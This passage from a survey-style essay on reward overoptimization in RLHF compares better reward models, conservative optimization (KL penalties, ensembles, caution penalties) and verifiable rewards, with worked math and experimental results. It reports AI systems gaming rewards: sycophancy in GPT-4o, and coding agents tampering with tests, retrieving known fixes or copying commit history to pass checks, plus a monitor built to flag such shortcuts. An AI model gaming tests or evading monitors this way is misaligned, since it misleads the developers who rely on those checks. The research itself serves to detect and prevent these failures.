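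Advocates of better reward models see GPT‑4o's sycophancy as a reward failure. In their view, training made highly rated responses more likely, as intended, but the ratings were flawed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The improvements listed in its later post-mortem concern testing and launch decisions and do not include a tighter limit on the optimizer.

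Those who favour conservative optimization can reply that OpenAI had several reward signals, expert testers and a live trial, and still launched without identifying the error. A tighter limit on how far the model could move from the previous GPT-4o might have reduced the flattery even though nobody was looking for it. The post-mortem gives no figures on how far the model had moved, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reasonable limit would have been enough. The reward-model camp explains the cause better, but its strategy depends on finding such errors in time.

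### Moving the failure point

The main objection to this strategy is that preference data are finite, so a reward model will always make errors on responses unlike those that people compared. Fixing one error only shifts the failure to another. Lamparth and colleagues add that the fix itself can push the policy towards another error.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The length penalty shortened responses, as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. These runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.02, which did not prevent the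 new bias.

A developer can easily miss such a substitution. The usual repair estimates how much the reward depends on length in a fixed set of responses and subtracts that amount. Testing the repair on the same set will show no dependence on length, because the subtraction removed it there. But the trained policy writes different responses, in which length, confidence and flattery may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out a substitution. They recommend optimizing at least two policies, or applying best-of-n to them, and checking the results for correctness, confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

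The experiment is stronger evidence against simple patches than against better reward models in general. At the milder setting, a 300-token response loses 12 points no matter how useful its content is. Unlike a flat penalty, a reward model trained on better comparisons could learn when length is worthwhile.

Supporters of reward work can accept that every reward model fails eventually, because a developer only needs the reward to remain reliable until the training run ends. The history of excessive refusals, as told in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fits this view because reducing them did not require a perfect reward. The refusals became less prominent as developers settled on a narrower set of harms, and the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

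Developers can also push back the failure point by updating the reward model during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that does this using the policy's own responses. Policies trained alongside the updated reward model outperformed those trained with ordinary GRPO, as did new policies trained with only the finished reward model. Training the reward model further on the original preference data improved it only marginally. However, the method is self-supervised, so it cannot add human judgements missing from the original data.

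A better reward model does not by itself settle how far to optimize, which depends on the run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a trained judge that reasons before scoring raised its policy to a peak of 803 Elo, but by step 460 the policy had fallen to 501. The policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542 at that step. Stopping at the peak would have preserved the better judge's benefit, but finding the peak required a gold rating that the judge could not provide.

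## The case for a more conservative optimizer

People who favour conservative optimization see the late decline under the trained judge as typical. Developers always train against a reward with errors they have not found, so the training method has to limit the harm those errors do.

### Why optimization finds the errors

A reward model's accuracy is an average over responses like the ones people compared. Training moves the policy away from those responses and towards whatever scores highest, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. In the three-response example from the first section, the reward model overrated the reference policy's output by an average of 0.04 points, because that policy rarely produced response C. The same reward model overrated the output of the optimal policy for β = 0.5 by an average of 2.14 points.

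Picking the highest-scoring response tends to pick an overrated one, even when the reward model's errors average out to zero. Suppose n responses are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The response with the highest error then gets the highest score. On average, the reward model overrates that response by about 1.5 points when n = 10 and about 3.2 points when n = 1,000. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives an upper limit on this average of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for a wider class of errors, or 2.1 and 3.7 points in these two cases. With normal errors, the overrating grows at the same rate as this limit, so searching through more responses keeps finding larger errors.

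Errors of this kind only slow the rise in gold reward, as the 2022 scaling paper noted. Errors are dangerous when they grow, or skew too high, on unfamiliar responses. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports both patterns in models that score partial solutions to visual mathematics problems. The errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger on an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. When a weaker policy had to finish the solutions, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same hazard in planning with a learned model of an environment, where a policy trained on predicted returns can exploit situations the model predicts badly.

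More labels would reduce a reward model's errors, but Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, doubt that labels could remove them all. Developers can collect representative examples of good responses, but they can't list every way a bad response might earn a high score. A conservative method needs only some indication of where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

### From a score to an effective reward

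The KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference policy, while pessimism penalizes uncertainty about the reward. To work out how much reward a response should lose for uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the scores the response might deserve.

They then imagine an opponent who can swap p for a less favourable distribution q, at a cost of β · KL(q ‖ p). The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

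effective reward = minimum over q of [average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p)]

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling, which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting that choice into the formula gives

effective reward = −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. If p is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

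effective reward = m − s²/(2β)

Suppose β = 1 and the reward model is fairly sure about response A, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It gives response B a higher mean, 2.5, but with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effective rewards are

A: 2.0 − 0.04/2 = 1.98

B: 2.5 − 2.25/2 = 1.375

Using the effective rewards instead of the means reverses the choice. If the reference policy produces each response half the time, the optimal policy picks B 62% of the time with the means and 35% of the time with the effective rewards. The effective rewards favor B again once β exceeds about 2.2, because a larger β penalizes the opponent more heavily for departing from p.

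Uncertainty can instead raise a response's score. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β · ln E[exp(r/β)], by treating the choice of response as Bayesian inference. This version adds the variance term, so B scores 3.625. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimization favors overrated responses, which makes overrating a response more dangerous than underrating it.

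The usual ways of combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of the pessimistic formula. The effective reward approaches the ensemble's average as β approaches infinity, and the lowest score (the worst-case rule) as β approaches zero. The variance penalty matches the formula exactly when the scores are normally distributed, and otherwise keeps only the first two terms of a longer series. The table applies the formulas to the ensemble from the first section, whose scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 average 3.2.

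| β | Exact effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −12.80 |

The two columns nearly agree when β is 1 or more. At β = 0.1, the variance rule rates the response far below the lowest of its five scores, which no distribution over those scores could justify. This matters because developers often use a β of 0.05 or less. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that caution about the reward can have its own coefficient. Their paper explains what the ensemble rules assume, but it has no experiments to show which works best.

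### Ensembles in best-of-n and PPO

Coste, Anwar and colleagues had already tested the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), using a version of the 2022 scaling experiment. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Most ensembles contained five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each. In some runs, the team flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

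The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract gives the gain as up to 70%.) The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization. Plain averaging did overoptimize with noisy labels, because one reward model that badly overrates a response can still pull up the average. The worst-case rule prevents this as long as at least one member scores the response correctly.

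Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to either rule prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), and the final gold score suffered significantly.

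These results partly rebut the complaint that conservative optimization gives up real gains. Ensembles still helped when Coste and colleagues used more data or proxy reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer can combine ensembles with better reward modeling. Ensembles of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

But the experiment gives little support for tying the variance penalty to the KL coefficient. When the team tracked disagreement during PPO, they multiplied the variance by 0.1, whereas the formula 1/(2β) gives 50 at β = 0.01. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen multiple may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty.

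### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

An ensemble needs several reward models. Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with one, using a method they call *caution*. They take the internal representation that a frozen reward model computes for a response and train a second, smaller network to predict it. The training examples are the policy's ordinary responses, with no labels. The predictor should do well on familiar text and badly on unusual text, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then picks the response with the highest value of

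reward − λ · prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea reverses a technique from exploration in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching states where its predictor fails.

They tested caution on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the OASST reward model and n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the best result at any n in brackets.

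| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Caution penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is a relative increase, and it matches the result of comparing the combined method's peak accuracy with the reward model's final accuracy. At n = 512, the gap between the combined method and the reward model alone is 9.6 percentage points.

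In the middle row, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. This suggests that much of the gain came from favoring typical responses. Some of the benefit also came from formatting. In one example, a wordy, wrong solution lacked the required marker before the final answer. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy problems the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted responses.

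The method depended on what the reward model had learned. When the team replaced the reward model's internal representation with that of a randomly initialized network, the best final accuracy on GSM8K was only 74.9%. So a cautious method can detect some of the responses that fool a reward model, at least where typical answers tend to be correct. It might do worse on a problem whose only good solution is unusual, because it can't distinguish unusual solutions that are correct from those that are wrong.

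### Errors that ensemble members share

Averaging and pessimism both work best when reward models make different mistakes. The five members of each ensemble in the Coste experiment started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. Even those ensembles did not prevent all reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

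Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula to show how much correlation costs. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Disagreement doesn't reveal the part of the error they share. Nor can any other analysis of their scores alone, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as human judgements or an exact check.

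Ensembles that save memory by sharing parameters are more prone to shared errors. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers attached to one frozen 2-billion-parameter model. This ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate reward models, but its members share everything except the final layer. Pretraining each member separately would make their errors more varied but require much more compute. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that more diverse ensembles mitigate reward hacking better but cannot fully eliminate it.

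Supporters of conservative optimization can answer that this is a reason to keep the KL penalty as well, because it restricts movement towards a response that all the reward models overrate. The two restraints address different failures, which may be why PPO needed both in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

### Uncertainty estimates under pressure

Pessimism also assumes that the uncertainty estimate is high where the reward is wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's actual error. Small ensembles also estimate uncertainty poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

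The selection argument also applies to the penalty. Training that maximizes reward minus estimated uncertainty favours responses that the reward model overrates and whose uncertainty is underestimated. A penalty that works on ordinary responses may therefore stop working on those from a heavily optimized policy. The uncertainty estimate can also be sensitive to the choice of predictor. In tests by Yu and colleagues, larger predictors matched the reward model's representation more closely but gave lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

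The PPO runs give some evidence that disagreement among reward models can remain useful during training. With noisy labels, disagreement rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when Coste and colleagues optimized the ensemble's average, but by only about 20% when they penalized variance. Without the penalty, the policy moved toward outputs on which the reward models disagreed, and the penalty mostly prevented this.

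Better labels could improve the estimates. Standard training uses only which response won, so it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on the strength of each preference, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. This would be work on the reward model, though its purpose is to make pessimism reliable.

### The price of too much caution

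Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that more conservative training can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β and then optimized each version against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking was 31 at the lowest β and 146 at the highest, the most conservative setting. This result is too weak to count against conservative training. Three settings are very few, and the gap between normalized proxy and true reward was negative for most of training, the opposite of what reward hacking should produce. They propose that a high β causes the hacking by narrowing the range of the policy's responses, but their measure of that range was almost the same at all three settings.

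There is better evidence that pessimism can give up real improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of preparing for errors in the reward. The standard method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The paper's alternative minimizes worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same possible reward.

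Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and the scores may contain up to 2 points of error in total. The worst-case method gives each response a probability of 50%, because favoring either one exposes the policy to a larger loss. Minimizing regret gives the first response 75% and the second 25%, which still hedges against error but uses the reward model's ranking.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, averaged the results over five random seeds, and measured improvement with a separate gold reward model. None of the methods below used an explicit KL penalty.

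| Training method | Peak improvement in gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based, with a budget that grows with KL | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Averaged ensemble | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Standard worst-case method | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The standard worst-case method moved the policy about as far as the regret-based one but gained little more than half as much. Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO. The experiment was small, and the regret-based method used gold scores to set its error budget and other parameters, but the result shows that a cautious method can lose more true quality than it protects. It doesn't clearly favour work on the reward either, because a method for training a more robust reward model peaked at only 0.87.

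The ensembles probably looked better in the earlier experiment partly because Coste and colleagues compared final scores after a fixed amount of optimization, which favors methods that prevent a late decline. Wang and colleagues compared peak scores, as if each method had been stopped at the right moment. A developer who can measure true quality often and reliably can stop near the peak and may gain little from pessimism. A developer who has only the proxy reward has more reason to accept a lower peak to guard against the decline.

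## The case that verifiable rewards remove the choice

A developer who has only a learned reward must decide how far to trust it. Supporters of verifiable rewards argue that many tasks don't need a learned reward. If a program can check whether a response is right, there is no reward model to improve and there are no reward model errors for a KL penalty to limit.

### From Tülu 3 to current practice

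*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the standard objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct response and zero otherwise. Training used about 30,000 prompts. Half came from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, where a program extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the known one. The other half set constraints on form, such as a word limit, which a program could also check.

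The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three target benchmarks, from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on GSM8K, but the verifiable reward alone worked better and gave less noisy results.

There is good reason to expect a check to hold up better than a reward model. Gao and his co-authors attributed most overoptimization in their 2022 experiment to responses unlike the reward model's training data. A program that compares two numbers has no training data, and unusual text around the answer does not change its result, so moving far from the reference policy does not in itself make the check less accurate.

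In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course, Lambert describes verifiable rewards as "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models" and concludes that the KL penalty now plays a smaller role. Many recipes for training reasoning models leave it out.

The Tülu 3 experiments support the claim that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization, but not that they are immune. When Lambert and colleagues reduced the KL penalty, the policy drifted further from its starting point, and its average score across all evaluations usually fell. Some 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other benchmarks. The check could grade every GSM8K answer in those runs correctly and still miss the damage, because it tested only grade-school mathematics and the team also wanted the model to be safe and knowledgeable. A sound check protects only the skill it tests, so something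 else, such as a KL penalty or the choice of an earlier checkpoint, has to protect the rest.

### False positives and false negatives

Checks are also sometimes wrong on the tasks they are supposed to cover. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team on training coding agents, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a false positive, an incorrect solution passes the tests, and training reinforces it. In a false negative, a correct solution fails, and training discourages it.

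Even a low rate of false positives can make a reward unreliable on hard tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test suite passes 2% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones. If the policy solves half of its attempts, about 2% of the attempts that earn reward are wrong. If it solves only 1%, about 71% of them are wrong, because the policy makes so many more wrong attempts. The same test suite therefore works well as a reward on easy tasks but poorly on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability, where developers most want to train.

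False negatives can also do harm, even though they only withhold reward. If the tests reject every legitimate solution to a task, all the honest attempts score zero, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical scores. Any response that does pass must have guessed an unstated requirement or found an exploit, so training on that task can reinforce only those behaviours.

### How often expert-built tests are flawed

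OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026. In each, a model edits a real code repository to fix a bug or add a feature, and passes if the project's tests pass. OpenAI had released the first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 to correct problems in an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. At least 16% of the benchmark is therefore flawed, even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

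The audit covered problems that models fail, where false negatives are most common, so it can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark and was poorly suited to finding false positives. It did find that every frontier model OpenAI tested could pass some tasks without solving them, by reproducing the original human-written fix. Those fixes were presumably in the models' training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. According to The Decoder, the audit found that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Some tasks were too strict, and others were vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code.

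The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. If 30% of those tasks were flawed, the best model must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes may have been legitimate, since a vague task can still have a reasonable solution, but a developer could not have identified them from the pass rate alone.

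Both benchmarks are for evaluating models, and a developer could use better tests for training, but this is difficult in practice because training needs far more tasks than a benchmark does and developers build many of them automatically. Few training tasks will get as much scrutiny as these two benchmarks did.

### Rewards for coding agents

The Qwen Team builds its training tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Its pipeline separates each change into a fix and its tests, and keeps the task only if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This shows that the tests can detect that particular fix, but not that they match the written instructions. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples of instructions that refer to private Slack discussions, and of tests that require a solution to reproduce a typing error.

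The team used a language-model agent to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Such tasks were much more common among those an earlier model had never solved, so a zero success rate was partly a sign of broken tasks. Training on the filtered set improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of the benchmark, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

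The report examined four kinds of verifier, including tests. The team wanted a verifier to be practical to run during training, faithful to what the user wants and hard for a policy to exploit. Tests are practical to run and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. The other verifiers cover more of it but rely more on judgement.

| Task | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
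| Fixing existing code | Test suite, with a monitor of the agent's actions | Tasks passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | Language-model judge that examines the page in use | Score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday coding help | Engineers' reactions in 125,528 recorded sessions | 28.1% on an internal benchmark, against 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning |
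| Writing a whole project | Agent that inspects and tests the code | 23.5 on a coding evaluation, against 21.6 with the same amount of unfiltered data |

Only the first row uses a strictly verifiable reward. Language models made the judgements in the other three, including the labels for the engineers' reactions. The gain in the last row is also modest. Training on all the unfiltered data, about twice as much, reached 24.8, so the agent's filtering mainly saved training data and compute.

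The experiment on fixing code is the best test of the third position, because the reward came from running tests. The team had already removed later commits from each repository's history and cut off network access where a task did not need it. These measures worked against some known shortcuts. For example, attempts that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution, which made up only 4% of the total, passed 72% of the time and so earned the reward more often than average.

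The team then added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network accesses and edits against a list of suspicious patterns and subtracts reward for matches. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed new attempts for shortcuts the list didn't cover, and the team added any that recurred. The table averages the results over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

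| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The policy with the higher pass rate was worse at solving the tasks legitimately. Late in the unmonitored run, clean performance fell sharply while the pass rate stayed high. This is overoptimization, and it happened without a learned reward model.

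The size of the improvement is less certain. The same monitor was used both in training and to classify passes as clean, so any shortcut it missed would count as a success. It could also flag an attempt whose final code was good. Still, the unmonitored figures show that training can produce a model that passes the tests much more often than it solves the task.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep updating the verifier along with the policy. The need to keep extending the monitor's list supports this conclusion for coding agents, but the experiments cover one company's models and don't establish it for all rewards. The conclusion also assumes that every verifier only approximates what the user wants, which is true of a test suite but much less true of a comparison with a known numerical answer.

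Replacing the reward model with tests did not remove the choice for coding. The team still spent considerable effort improving the reward with the monitor and the task filter.

### What a KL penalty does with a pass-or-fail reward

Restraining the optimizer also remains relevant. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses rewards that equal 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Without a penalty, any policy that always passes earns the maximum reward, so infinitely many policies are equally good, from one that repeats a single passing answer to one that uses them all.

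A KL penalty breaks the tie. In the formula for the optimum from the first section, each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), which is exp(1/β) for passing responses and 1 for failing ones. Passing responses therefore become more likely relative to failing ones, but the ratios among passing responses stay the same. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which is what a developer would get by sampling from the reference and discarding every failure. Of all the policies that always pass, this one is closest to the reference in KL.

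Dymetman discusses the diversity of correct answers, but the result also applies to exploits. Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.19 to correct answers that pass, 0.01 to exploits that pass and 0.80 to answers that fail. The optimum depends on β as follows.

| | Fails | Correct and passes | Exploit that passes | Correct share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 95% |
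| β = 1 | 59.5% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 95% |
| β = 0.5 | 35.1% | 61.6% | 3.2% | 95% |
| β = 0.2 | 2.6% | 92.5% | 4.9% | 95% |
| β approaching 0 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The penalized optimum keeps the 95-to-5 split at every β. Without a penalty, a policy that always exploits the check is as optimal as one that never does, because both earn a reward of 1 on every attempt.

The penalized objective can also rank particular policies. At β = 0.1, the reference conditioned on passing has a KL divergence from the original reference of ln(1/0.20) = 1.61 nats and scores 1 − 0.161 = 0.839. A policy that produces only the exploits, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats and scores 0.539. One that produces only the correct answers has a divergence of ln(1/0.19) = 1.66 nats and scores 0.834. The penalty gives the exploit-only policy a much lower score than the other two, but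 it also slightly lowers the score for removing the exploits, which make up 5% of passing answers, because doing so moves the policy further from the reference.

These results are calculated from the formula, not measured on a trained model. They also assume that most of the reference model's passing answers are correct. If the task were so hard that the reference gave correct answers a probability of only 0.002 and exploits 0.01, the penalized optimum would keep that ratio, so 17% of passing answers would be correct and 83% would be exploits. The penalty would then help to preserve the exploits, and only a better check could remove them.

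Even when several policies are optimal, unpenalized training may be more likely to reach some than others. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting policy even without a penalty. In the example above, such training would at first sample 19 correct passes for every exploit. This favors correct answers early on, but if the policy did drift towards exploits, the reward would not correct it.

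A KL penalty also does not guarantee the 95-to-5 split in practice. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network may not. Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first and last symbols match. Nine sequences pass. In the trained policy, each symbol's probability could depend only on the previous symbol, so the policy could not reproduce the reference's spread over all nine. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

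When β is small, the reward for passing outweighs the KL penalty so heavily that the policy converges on whichever passing answers are easiest to represent. In this example those answers were legitimate. In a coding task, the easiest answer might be a trick that works on many problems, and a weak penalty could then lead to far more exploitation than the formula predicts. Dymetman suggests replacing the usual KL penalty with an objective that rewards covering all the reference's passing answers. This should reduce the collapse, but the answers to cover would still include exploits.

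### Which tasks have sound checkers

The third position is strongest where the check and the goal are nearly the same. Examples include mathematics problems with a known final answer, puzzles with exact rules, and proofs in a formal language that a program can verify line by line. Some errors remain. A program may reject 1/2 because the stored answer is 0.5, or accept a correct number that came from faulty reasoning. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the question someone meant to ask. Developers can find and fix many of these errors, and a policy can't easily create new ones by writing unusual text.

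Constraints on form are just as easy to check, but a response can contain exactly 100 words, as requested, and still be useless. Lambert and colleagues found overoptimization on such prompts in the Tülu 3 experiments, so a developer who trains on them still needs some measure of response quality.

Software with a test suite is a harder case. Tests cover a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on others. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a workaround that hides a bug's symptom can pass the same tests as a fix for its cause. Better tests catch more of these failures, and a monitor can catch some shortcuts, but a strong policy trained for long enough against an ordinary test suite has the opportunity and incentive to find what the tests miss.

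No sound checker exists for much of what people ask language models to do. No program can verify that an explanation is clear, that advice suits the person asking or that a web page is pleasant to use. Even a large software project usually starts from a description that omits most of the details. Developers who train on these tasks have to use a reward model, a language-model judge or human feedback, so they still have to decide how much effort to put into the reward and how tightly to restrain the policy.

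## What has been proved about each approach

For tasks without a sound checker, several theorems give conditions under which a learned reward or a restraint on the optimizer works. Their conclusions differ mainly because their assumptions about the reward model's errors differ.

### Independent errors

Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true reward and X is the reward model's error. Suppose X is normally distributed and independent of V, so that the reward model overrates good and bad responses equally often. The optimum formula from the first section multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(U/β), which splits into two factors:

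exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

The second factor favours overrated responses regardless of their quality. So at any β, the optimal policy has the same distribution of true reward as it would with a perfect reward model. Lowering β can only raise the average of V, so overoptimization cannot occur.

The error does waste some of the KL. Suppose V is also normal, and V and X each have a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect reward model, the optimal policy at 10 nats raises V by √20, or about 4.5 points. With the error, half of the KL goes into favouring overrated responses, and V rises by √10, or about 3.2 points.

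*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalizes a related result from the 2022 scaling paper. Its theorem covers independent errors with light tails (roughly, extreme errors become rarer at least exponentially fast). If true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero, so more conservative optimization only gives up improvement under these assumptions.

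Independence is essential to this result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It still averages zero at every level of quality. If a developer keeps only responses with a proxy reward above 1, their true reward averages 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the average to 0.34, because most of the responses that pass are now mediocre ones with lucky scores. At very high thresholds the average approaches 1 and does not grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, apparently a slip, but the conclusion is the same.)

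### Heavy-tailed errors

In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can hardly improve true reward, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

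An invented case shows how little KL this can take. Suppose the reference policy gives one worthless response a probability of 10⁻¹², and the reward model overrates it by 10⁶ points. A new policy produces it once in a thousand attempts. When a policy raises a response's probability from q to a much larger but still small value p, the KL is about p · ln(p/q), so here

KL ≈ 0.001 · ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02 nats

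gain in average proxy reward ≈ 0.001 · 10⁶ = 1,000 points

An optimizer can exploit the error much less if it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the average error by m requires at least m²/2 nats of KL divergence, so 0.02 nats can raise it by at most 0.2 points.

Both errors have a standard deviation of about 1 under the reference policy, since 10⁻¹² × (10⁶)² = 1. The two reward models are therefore equally accurate by average squared error, yet at the same KL, one produces 5,000 times as much false reward as the other.

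A KL penalty would not keep the policy from producing the response more than one time in a thousand either. Producing it every time gives a KL divergence of 27.6 nats, which is a penalty of 1.4 points at β = 0.05, and the reward is a million points. But the theorem proves only that such policies exist. The reference policy would need about a trillion attempts to produce this response once, so ordinary training would probably never find it. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

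Bounded rewards rule out this failure. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can raise the average score by at most 0.1. Any reward model that reads a limited amount of text has a highest possible score, but some scores may still be extreme enough to behave like a heavy tail in practice. Clipping the scores can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent rewarded for clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a huge gain to a large one if both exceed the limit. Bounds also don't prevent ordinary overoptimization, which occurred in the first section's three-response example with scores of only 1 to 4.

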